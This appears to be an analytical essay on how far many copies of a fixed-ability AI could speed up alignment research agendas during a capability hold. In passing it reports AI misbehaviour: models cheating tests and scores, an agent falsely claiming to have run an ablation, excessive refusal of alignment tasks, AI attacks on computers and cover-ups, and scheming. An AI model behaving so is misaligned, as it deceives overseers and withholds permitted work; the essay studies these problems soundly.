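Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. Each contestant ran one experiment at a time, so the multiplier measures sequential time. A series of dependent experiments that takes an expert 40 hours would take Opus 5.5 about 17. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that extra time lets a researcher use more results before deciding what to try next, whereas extra chips only allow more experiments in each round. Better judgment reduces the number of experiments that must be run in sequence, which more copies of an equally good researcher would not do.

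It does so partly by making some experiments unnecessary. A researcher who can predict a result confidently enough doesn't need to wait for it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results in the same run. The best model closed about half the gap between predicting no change in the score and making the most accurate predictions that random variation allows.

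The multiplier has recently doubled about every three months as new models replaced old ones, but a workforce of fixed ability can't count on that improvement. It can spend more on thinking instead. In one test, Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning while it waited for each experiment. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

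Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score itself mattered by hiding it in altered versions of four problems. The models knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, so they had to build their own measure of progress. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, either drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human experts had seen the score. Even so, the models still made progress, at about half their earlier efficiency. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data for testing, which often predicted the hidden score badly.

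Conceptual alignment work is harder than these altered problems because there is no hidden score to guess. Models also had trouble judging how much weight to give a result. The people who made the best human attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the models nor the people in the study did anything very original. Every component of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified already existed in the literature, as did every component of the human submissions.

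### Choosing what to work on

*TasteVal* gave everybody the problem, while *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) left more of the choice of problem open by having an AI agent build benchmarks for other AI research agents. This is close to the five-day step in the deception project, because the agent has to decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it. Over ten rounds, the agent revised its benchmark using other models' scores and AI judges' assessments of its validity. The judges were necessary because the agent could most easily make the benchmark harder by including tasks that are impossible to solve.

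A person gave the agent either no direction, one sentence about what to target, or a detailed specification with a list of sources. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, which did not help build the benchmarks, scored on the finished versions. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

| Human direction | Judging replies to reviewers | Avoiding known dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 83.1 | 90.7 |
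| Detailed specification and sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

With no direction, the agent chose its own subject and produced a benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 98, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish between strong models. Li and colleagues conclude that human input still matters most in deciding what to build, and that it has to be concrete.

The evidence is thin. Each benchmark has only ten tasks, and the figure of 98 comes from one run on a subject that nobody else tried. The detailed specifications also came with sources, so either the detail or the sources could have made the difference. A fairer test of using more agents would start a hundred without direction and keep the best valid benchmark. If one of them matched the directed agent, extra copies could replace the person's advice.

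Even if agents can't write their own specifications, a person can write one that any number of agents can use. The supply of people becomes a limit when a laboratory wants its agents to do different things. A thousand agents, each building a different useful benchmark, might need a thousand specifications. People could write these in parallel, but few people are available to do so.

### Can many cheap trials replace taste?

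Wen and colleagues argue that AARs may not need much research taste if they can try enough ideas and each one takes little compute to test. On a task with a score, bad ideas score poorly and can be dropped.

Suppose one idea in ten from an expert works, but only one in a hundred from an AAR. The expert needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and the AAR needs 299. If each attempt takes an hour on a small model and costs $22, the rate per AAR-hour in the first Anthropic experiment, the 270 extra attempts cost about $6,000. The argument that more attempts can make up for weaker taste is therefore strong for outcome-gradable tasks, and the AARs' results on weak-to-strong supervision and on the ten alignment failures support it.

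If a person needs half a day to judge each attempt, the expert's 29 attempts take about 15 days to judge and the AAR's 299 take about 150. If the judge also wrongly approves one in twenty bad ideas, the approved ideas would include about three good ones from each batch, plus about one bad one from the expert's and fifteen from the AAR's. About five in six of the AAR's approved ideas would then be bad.

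So making many attempts can replace research taste only as far as the results are easy to score accurately. Nobody has shown that this works for choosing a research agenda, where a trial might take a year and people might still disagree about whether the agenda had succeeded. In one experiment, even with a score, the AARs did better when a person first gave them different directions to pursue, but in the other they did not.

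### Errors that copies share

A reviewer who knows that a result is doubtful can leave it out. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about results that people check, approve and then rely on. Their argument assumes that no AI is sabotaging the research. They describe an automated alignment program whose final product is an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of how likely it is that the next model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the assessment is too optimistic, the developers release a misaligned model while believing that it's safe.

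Producing the assessment involves what Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise" tasks, which are fuzzy and prone to systematic human error. One is deciding how far the results of an honesty test on a weaker model apply to a stronger one. Another is steering the research as a whole, which includes noticing when a promising direction is no longer worth the effort.

Other sciences also have such tasks, and they correct their mistakes through further work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. Physicists abandoned the idea after first experiments and then relativity counted against it. This took decades, but the error did little harm in the meantime. If a powerful model is misaligned, people might discover the error only after releasing the model.

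Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to contain errors that are harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test can read. Copies of a model share weights and training, so they may all make the same mistakes.

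Their example of the last problem is a set of ten papers that all provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. Some invented numbers illustrate how much the shared assumption can weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and that a study always gives a reassuring result if it isn't and does so half the time if it is. After ten reassuring studies, someone who treats them as independent will put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and every study would then look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, the chance is about 9%.

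| Reassuring studies | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance with the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 9.1% |

Another 990 studies barely change the true risk, but they make the mistaken estimate look overwhelmingly well supported. One good test of the theory would be more useful than all of them. A hundred thousand copies could run that test too, if anyone realized that the estimate depended on the theory.

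Shared errors have one advantage. When a thousand copies all make the same mistake, a reviewer who spots it once can have it corrected everywhere, whereas a thousand different mistakes would have to be found one by one. Reviewers unlike the copies, such as another company's model or a person from a rival school of thought, are therefore especially valuable.

Bowkis and colleagues argue, with examples, that AI-generated research could contain more errors than human research after review, but nobody has measured the difference. Some of their examples concern dishonesty in current models, which is mostly easy to catch. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. That rate doesn't show that subtler errors are as common. But human researchers share assumptions too, as the years of feature labeling showed, and a larger workforce would make it easier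 to build a lot of work on a shared assumption before anybody questioned it.

### Using experiments to check arguments

Carlsmith proposes automating checkable research first, which could help developers improve the evaluation of conceptual work. They could use the extra labor from automation to learn when to trust an AI's judgment about questions that no experiment settles directly. For example, agents could study when a model that learns to reason well on checkable problems also reasons well about these questions.

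Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would fit this plan. Researchers could choose questions that a specialist can judge and other people can't, give the non-specialists different kinds of AI help, and see whose verdicts come closest to the specialist's. They could give an agent the notes from halfway through a finished project it has never seen, and compare its conclusions with the original team's. One group of agents could also hide errors in a collection of papers for another group to find. These experiments all have known answers, so programs could do much of the scoring. Thousands of copies of an agent could try different review methods at once.

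The weak point is generalizing from these questions to the ones that matter. A method that helps amateurs catch up with specialists might fail where no specialist exists. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar objection to training models to predict the results of honesty tests. If the tests don't measure honesty, the model only gets better at predicting the results of bad tests.

They also doubt that splitting a hard judgment into easier ones will be enough. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person may only have to judge the one step on which the systems disagree. That works well when the answer follows from a chain of deductions. But a safety assessment relies on many interdependent probabilities, and existing methods don't have a good way to recombine them once they have been separated.

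Carlsmith's plan is still the most promising use of a large workforce on conceptual problems, because parallel experiments can at least make those problems easier to score. It will need some human labor that copies can't replace. Based on the time that Baig and colleagues allowed for reading and discussion, their 92 pairs took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each usable comparison. A benchmark ten times as large would need about 900 hours, which is a lot of labor, but thirty researchers working in parallel could do it in a week. The plan would not shorten a chain of ideas that really depend on one another.

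### A thousand results a day

Reviewers may not keep up, even with good methods. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to miss more mistakes when they have to review a large volume of AI-generated work quickly.

If a workforce produces 1,000 results a day and a group of reviewers can check 100, the backlog grows by 900 a day. At the end of a 90-day waiting period, the reviewers have checked 9,000 results and 81,000 are waiting, which would take them more than two years to check. Doubling the number of copies producing results would not increase the number checked. Ten times as many reviewers could check each day's results the same day.

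The queue can nevertheless delay serial work badly. A project might have two steps that each take a day, where the second can't start until somebody has checked the first. If the reviewers take results in order, they get to the first one around day 10. The second step is finished on day 11, but 9,900 results are then ahead of it, so it isn't checked until around day 110, and two days of research have taken more than three months. Checking those two results as soon as they appeared would have avoided nearly all of the delay.

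To do that, they need to know which results to look at first, which again takes taste. Suppose 50 of each day's 1,000 results are important. Reviewers who pick 100 at random will see about five of them. If an AI filter correctly classifies 60% of the important results and 60% of the unimportant ones, and the reviewers choose their 100 only from what it flags, they will see about seven. With a filter that is 77% accurate on both, they will see about 15, and with one that is 95% accurate, about 48. The scores from *TASTE* aren't error rates of this kind, but the example shows that a judge only slightly better than chance would help little, while a good one would help a lot.

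Reviewers could also check a random sample to estimate how many of the results are wrong, though they wouldn't know which ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent distill a large collection of research into a few new papers, which would be short enough for people to read. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the conclusions of the whole collection from those papers alone. But if the original papers share an error, the new papers will repeat it and still score well.

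Software companies already have this kind of queue, because people usually review each change to the code. Faulty code often fails a test or crashes in front of a user, and somebody reverses the change. Alignment researchers lack this help, because a wrong conclusion about a future model may cause no trouble until that model is in use. Reviewers who had started to miss mistakes might therefore get no warning.

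## Which research agendas a workforce of fixed ability would speed up

A laboratory that can assign a hundred thousand copies of an AI system to alignment still has to choose which research agendas to give them. A research agenda is a program of work with its own goal and methods, and most agendas mix tasks that copies can divide with tasks that they can't. Nobody has tested experimentally how much adding copies would speed up a whole agenda, so the evidence is mostly the judgment of people in the field. Some of the most detailed judgments date from March 2026, before AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

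### Three ways of sorting agendas

In the March 2026 essay *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, parallelism is one of five things to ask about an agenda:

1. How easily can people seem to be making progress when they aren't?
2. Can many people work on it without waiting for one another?
3. How easily does it split into short tasks?
4. How quickly does it lead toward aligning superintelligence?
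5. How easily could somebody persuade an AI company to spend its AI labor on it?

When ability is fixed, having short tasks matters nearly as much to an agenda as being able to use many workers. If models keep improving, an agenda whose smallest useful task takes a month can get help once a model can work for that long. During a capability hold, no such model arrives, so the agenda gets little help unless someone finds a way to split the task.

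The amount of work an agenda needs also matters. In the essay's made-up example, one group tries to prevent scheming by making models far more robust against adversarial inputs. Another uses interpretability to find the parts of a model that hold its objectives, and makes those parts robust. The author expects the second group to finish much sooner if both get equal help from AI. Companies must also be persuaded to pursue an agenda. The author's example is infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn in a world too complicated for it to model exactly. The author sees little chance that companies would devote all their automated researchers to it, even if it turned out to be the best path to alignment.

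Cotton-Barratt instead sorts research by type of work, into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on particular systems, and counts benchmark design as conceptual research. Empirical alignment research needs almost the same skills as research that makes AI more capable, so companies will automate it anyway, and Cotton-Barratt sees no need to hurry them. Good specifications of the metrics this labor should measure or improve will be scarce. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable way to tell whether it has made progress.

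In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Africa (2026) considers how soon AI can do individual tasks. This depends on five properties: how easily people can check the result, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback comes, how much training data exists for that type of work, and how many fields it draws on. These properties tend to be correlated, so Africa groups tasks into four categories.

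| Category | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical work | Run a set of benchmarks on a new model | Nearly full automation in 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for flattery | Continued progress, probably slower in theory |
| C. Formalization | Define deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold speed-up, no big change within 18 months |
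| D. Strategic judgment | Decide which research directions matter | Probably the last to go |

Africa thinks most of the agendas on Africa's team are stuck at formalization, since three of the five had not found the right precise questions. That would severely limit how much copies can speed them up. If formalization takes half of an agenda's time and AI doubles its speed, the whole agenda can go at most four times as fast, even if copies finish everything else instantly. If formalization takes a fifth of the time, the limit is ten times as fast.

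Africa tentatively estimated from benchmark scores that AI would automate well-specified mathematics 6 to 12 months later than empirical machine learning. That forecast has held up poorly, since AI systems had proved hundreds of theorems by October. Africa also cites the view that theoretical computer science would go slowly because people can't easily check the step that turns a messy problem into an abstract one. The October results don't count against this view, because people had already taken that step for those problems.

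Neither Cotton-Barratt nor Africa measures how much one step depends on another. A task can be well within a model's ability and still occupy only one copy at a time if each step depends on the one before. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* considers dependence but gives each agenda a single label. Most agendas contain work from at least three of Africa's categories.

### Training against measured failures

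A workforce of fixed ability would speed up the search for training to remove bad behaviors that benchmarks can measure. The AARs did this kind of search for ten failures, such as deception and flattery. Teams of copies can work on different failures at the same time, each search takes about two days, and a program scores the results.

The longest chain of steps includes more than the search for methods: somebody builds and validates the benchmarks, the copies look for methods, and the developers then have to combine the best ones in a single model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* points out that reducing one failure can make another worse, so searching for fixes to ten failures separately makes the last step look easier than it is. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers therefore had it address all ten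 failures together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. Ten fixes developed separately would form 45 pairs that might conflict. Copies could test all the pairs at once, but only after the fixes existed, and every repair would need another test.

The researchers also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks. To find out, developers have to apply the fix, run the other training and then test again.

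The people running these experiments think AI labor could become practical in the near term for failures that can already be measured, and they put the cost of an AAR's model use at roughly $4 an hour. But copies have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anybody to measure. One proposed remedy is a forecasting model that learns from past generations of AI systems what is likely to go wrong in the next one, though it would have few generations to learn from. Another is a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly found failure into a realistic test. This looks more useful here because the whole search has to wait for the test, so producing the test sooner would shorten the serial part of the work.

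### Evaluation and auditing

Evaluators test how a model behaves, and auditors search the model and its training for hidden problems. As with Petri and Bloom, the test conversations can all run at once. The longest series of steps that must be done in order is the repeated revision of scenarios and measures.

This agenda includes work from three of Africa's categories. Running existing tests on a new model is specified work. Designing a test for steganography, in which models hide messages in ordinary text, is open-ended technical work. Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough for researchers to be confident in a test for it is formalization. A thousand copies would finish running the existing tests almost immediately but might hardly speed up the formalization.

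Even the part that looks easy requires judgment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent searching for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the setting, how to interpret what happened and how to present it. Africa reports that Claude refuses too many alignment tasks. A thousand copies would probably refuse much the same tasks and leave those undone. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes work at Arcadia Impact in which researchers used scores as stand-ins for alignment questions. Models told to raise the score often misunderstood the intent of the task and sometimes cheated.

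Copies would help most with what Cotton-Barratt calls direct work, such as auditing the environments in which a model trains. Suppose a company has 50,000 training environments, and a copy needs an hour to search each one for ways to earn reward by cheating. Ten copies would take almost seven months and a thousand would take about two days, since no copy needs to know what another has found. A person can confirm a reported loophole by watching an agent use it. Missed loopholes are harder to count, but the company could plant a few hundred and see how many the copies find.

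Tests of the strongest models may take longer in future, however many copies run them. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a minimum testing period and expects more capable models to have problems that short tests rarely reveal, involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory. If a problem takes three weeks to develop, observing it requires running the model for at least three weeks.

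### Interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, now wants early proof that an idea is useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about that change, the speaker says researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally two weeks, and then look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they haven't, they try another approach or problem. The speaker warns that most directions are not fruitful, which is a reason to follow many at once. A laboratory with enough chips could give each of a thousand hunches to a different copy, but ideas that depend on the results would still have to wait for the next round.

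According to the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the bottleneck in interpretability research moved in 2025 from having agents run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they did. The speaker's evaluation system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether a rerun gives the same result, and whether the finding extends to new cases. The work exposed failures such as an agent claiming to have done an ablation (switching off part of a model to see what changes) when the code showed otherwise. Researchers need automated evaluators to keep up, but they don't yet have the tools to check whether those evaluators are reliable.

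*Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more hopeful, because programs may be able to verify progress in interpretability. Its author thinks useful automated progress is likely, but perhaps only for safety problems with well-specified objectives. The essay cites power-seeking as an area that lacks automatic verification, so similar progress shouldn't be assumed there. AARs have since reduced power-seeking in a small model, because researchers had benchmarks for one version of it. So an agenda's place in any of these schemes can change when somebody builds a good measure, although a benchmark for power-seeking in small models covers only part of the original worry.

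The same essay predicts that developing new interpretability paradigms will take AI systems that can handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours. In March, Africa estimated that the best models could handle tasks that take humans up to about 14.5 hours (possibly an overestimate), and that this length was doubling every 129 days. If that trend continued, the limit would be around 60 hours in early December 2026. If AI ability were then held fixed from now on, the workforce would stay near the bottom of the essay's range for as long as the hold lasted. A thousand copies that can each handle a 60-hour project could complete a 1,000-hour project only if somebody could split it into pieces.

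Goodfire, which published *You and Your Research Agent* and whose researchers and engineers all use AI tools daily, believes interpretability will soon have "scaling laws", meaning that people could use more computing power and predictably get models that are easier to understand and control. If the company is right, interpretability is among the agendas a large workforce would speed up most. One reason to doubt this is that years of feature labeling produced many labels but little understanding.

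Anthropic's interpretability team has taken on work that suits copies better. Lindsey describes a growing need to find the causes of real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A separate team of copies can investigate each incident. Within an investigation, though, the agents have to see what they find in the model's activations before they know where to look next.

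### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the search for ways, such as debate, in which people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge unaided.

Africa uses Google DeepMind's research on debate as an example of work that went slowly despite a very strong team with access to automation. Many of the obstacles were hard to foresee. For example, AI juries agreed with one another too much, and the team needed benchmarks and datasets to improve against. Training is also difficult because a debate lasts many turns and the reward is sparse and often wrong. The longest chain of serial steps is therefore designing a form of debate, training the debaters, seeing how it fails and redesigning it. Copies could run fifty designs in parallel and find the first problem with each in the same week, but most second problems only appear after somebody fixes the first.

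Researchers can check a method on questions that specialists can already answer, but not yet on the harder questions where it matters most. Bowkis and colleagues write that people can reliably test alignment methods only on models that are weaker than humans, and that the methods may stop working beyond that level. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith finds it hard to see how these methods would let average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

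In weak-to-strong supervision, a closely related problem, researchers introduced the measure of success in 2023, and the AARs at Anthropic later needed only five days to bring it close to its maximum. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent such metrics and research paradigms only at a later stage of automation. They also warn that an agent's metric is more likely than a person's to have a flaw nobody notices, which would affect every result that other agents optimize against it. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent debate, so their caution about handing this work to AI comes partly from within that agenda.

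### Eliciting latent knowledge and agent foundations

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report the information it has even when nobody can check the answer. For example, a model guarding a vault might detect that a thief has tampered with the camera, while the picture still looks normal to the vault's owner. They worked on the problem by proposing a training method, looking for a case where it would fail, and proposing another method that handled that case. These rounds form a serial chain, and most of the work in each round is thinking.

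*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* classifies one of the central difficulties, matching the concepts inside a model to human ones, as serial work. It also lists Christiano among the people who hope AI labor will greatly speed up their research. Both could be right, because copies of an AI can look for failure cases in parallel, as they can with counterexamples in mathematics. If a researcher needs one week to devise a method and another to find its flaw, a large enough search could cut each round from two weeks to little more than one. The results of 2026 suggest that if somebody also turned the problem into a precise conjecture, a proof might follow within weeks. But a proof of the wrong conjecture might come just as quickly, and no program could check whether the conjecture was the right one.

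Researchers can also study a simpler version of the problem by training a model to keep a secret and scoring methods by how often they extract it. Copies could start on this immediately. The results would be weak evidence about a model that knows things no person does, because here the researchers already know the secret.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. The longest sequence of dependent steps in this work is developing the concepts. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives the agenda as an example of serial work. A computer can check the theorems, but no experiment yet shows whether the definitions fit real AI systems. Among people who value this work, Soares was particularly doubtful that more labor could replace time, though he wrote before AI could prove hard theorems. Current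 models would greatly help a theorist who already has a definition and wants to know what follows from it.

Africa mentions two developments that could change the outlook for both agendas. One is a tool that quickly derives testable predictions from a proposed definition, which would give conceptual work some of the feedback it lacks. The other is that research taste may turn out to be mostly reasoning and search, so a machine could find by searching what feels to a person like an intuitive leap. During a hold, copies could work on such a tool, but better taste would have to wait if it requires a stronger model.

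### An illustration in numbers

Nobody has measured the serial shares in the next table. They are invented to match the ranking suggested by these judgments, and the speed-ups are calculated from them using Amdahl's law.

| Agenda (illustration only) | Assumed serial share | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against measured failures | 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
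| Evaluation and auditing | 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Interpretability | 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Scalable oversight | 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Agent foundations | 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The guesses matter most for the agendas near the top of the table. If the serial share of interpretability is really 5%, a thousand copies speed it up almost 20 times instead of five. If the share for agent foundations is 60% instead of 80%, the speed-up only rises from 1.2 to 1.7. A laboratory that wanted to improve this table should start by measuring the serial shares of the agendas that look parallel. For the last two agendas, it would learn more by testing whether present models can do the serial steps, since the formula assumes that copies can do every step.

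The table also treats each agenda as a fixed amount of work with one serial share, which fits some agendas badly. For example, the same row includes auditing 50,000 environments, which has almost no serial part, and defining deception, which may be almost entirely serial.

### What the length of a hold changes

A capability hold provides both calendar time and labor. Either can largely substitute for the other in parallel work, but serial work benefits only from the time.

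Suppose two agendas would each take one researcher ten years, and the laboratory puts a thousand copies on each. If 5% of the first agenda's work must be done serially, it takes about six months, so a 90-day hold covers half of it and a two-year hold is four times as long as it needs. If 80% of the second agenda's work must be done serially, it takes eight years, so a 90-day hold covers 3% of it and a two-year hold covers a quarter. The second year of a two-year hold would therefore add nothing to the parallel agenda, which would already be finished, but would advance the serial one as much as the first year did.

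In November 2026, Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The table shows how many steps of different lengths fit one after another. Its first two rows use the durations of actual searches.

| Length of one step | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (one team's search for a fix to a measured failure) | 7 | 30 | 45 | 365 |
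| 5 days (the weak-to-strong search) | 2 | 12 | 18 | 146 |
| 2 weeks (exploring one idea in interpretability) | 1 | 4 | 6 | 52 |
| 1 year (a slow theoretical step) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The proposed wait is therefore long enough for 12 to 45 successive searches of two to five days each. That is a lot, since one search per failure was enough to beat the human researchers' ideas. The wait is too short for a step that takes a calendar year, but at the fifteenfold speed guessed at earlier, AI researchers would do a year of human thinking in 24 days, and three such steps would fit into 90 days. That only helps if present models can do the thinking, and Africa's forecast for formalization suggests that they mostly can't.

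#### How much time the wait really adds

Theoretical work that doesn't depend on any particular model can continue before, during and after the 60- or 90-day wait, so the wait helps this work only to the extent that it delays superintelligence. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because the company continues its research with the best model it has already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

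Four months is enough for 25 more five-day searches or nine more two-week explorations. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much.

Adding up the waits gives a misleading estimate of the delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude after AI starts to improve itself in earnest. Six waits of 60 days come to almost a year, nearly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found. Häggström's complaint is about Anthropic's commitment, and six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days even if research stopped during them.

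Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Postponing a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Pausing one activity thus adds little serial time if the company can continue the others.

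The larger disagreement is about how long the chain of serial steps is. Lifland does not think people are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up safety research, and wants many years of slowdown. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely without a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Neither lists the remaining steps, so the chain's length is a matter of judgment for both. Carlsmith considers running out of time a serious way to fail, even with AI researchers as good as the best human ones, and says he has no fancy answer beyond putting in the work and making the time.

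### When the backlog runs out

At the start of a hold, copies could work through projects that people already want done, such as the backlog at Anthropic that Wen and colleagues describe. No laboratory has published the length of its backlog.

How long a list of research projects lasts depends more on how many new projects each finished one leads to than on the list's length. Suppose a laboratory has 500 good projects that take five days each, and enough copies and chips to run them all at once. If every two finished projects lead to one new one on average, the second round has 250 projects and the third has 125. After 25 days, the laboratory has done 97% of all the projects it will ever find, and most of its copies have nothing useful to work on. If every ten lead to nine new ones, it completes about 4,250 projects in 90 days and still has 75 for the next round. If every ten lead to eleven,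 it completes about 22,800 in the same time, and the work keeps growing for as long as the hold lasts.

People who come up with new questions or better measures raise that ratio, so, as Africa also argues, direction-setting becomes more valuable as execution becomes more plentiful. Conceptual work done before a hold may be especially valuable. A good measure of deception finished the week before would give thousands of copies something to do on the first day. If the same measure arrived in week twelve of a 90-day wait, there would be time for at most one or two searches. Cotton-Barratt's advice to specify better targets now, before empirical labor becomes plentiful, is consistent with this.

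Once the good projects run out, copies can check old results, which would be useful for a long time in many fields. They can also work on serial agendas, with each group following a different idea and most expecting to fail. Running more variations on finished projects would mainly lengthen the queue for human reviewers.

One reader of *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* estimated a roughly 93% chance that people would hand over enough alignment work to justify research on how to do it well. But the reader saw only a 14% chance that this would lead to a good future unless humans themselves solved what the reader considers the obvious problems. The reader gives no calculation behind either estimate.

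### Work that needs a stronger model

Some alignment work, such as research on the unwritten reasoning of Claude Mythos 5.2, can't start until the model it concerns exists. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has likewise reported that people can learn less from the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If researchers had held capability at the earlier level, they could have built tools for reading a model's internal activity, but they couldn't have tested them on models that leave this much of their reasoning unwritten.

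The plan to have each generation of agents help align the next is also serial. Copies of an agent may shorten the work on each generation, but they can't assess a generation before it has been trained.

It therefore matters a great deal whether a hold stops developers from building stronger models or only from using them. If developers can't build them, researchers can still prepare, for instance by training today's models to show the problems they expect, but they can't check whether stronger models would have those problems. Amodei's proposal restricts only the use of a new model to make later ones more capable, so alignment researchers may study the model and even use it in their own research. During such a hold, the alignment workforce could be stronger than the one doing capability research, so its ability wouldn't be strictly fixed.

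annawang's version is stricter about use. For a minimum number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, a developer could use a new model internally only for safety testing. Training could continue in the meantime. annawang decided against stopping it, partly because developers would then submit fewer early versions of their models for testing.

A developer can save serial time by testing a half-trained model while training continues, so that some of the testing is finished when the final model is ready. But the final model may behave differently, and then the tests have to start again. If a problem takes a month to appear, a 60-day wait leaves time to find it, fix it quickly and run the test once more, but no time for another attempt if the fix fails.
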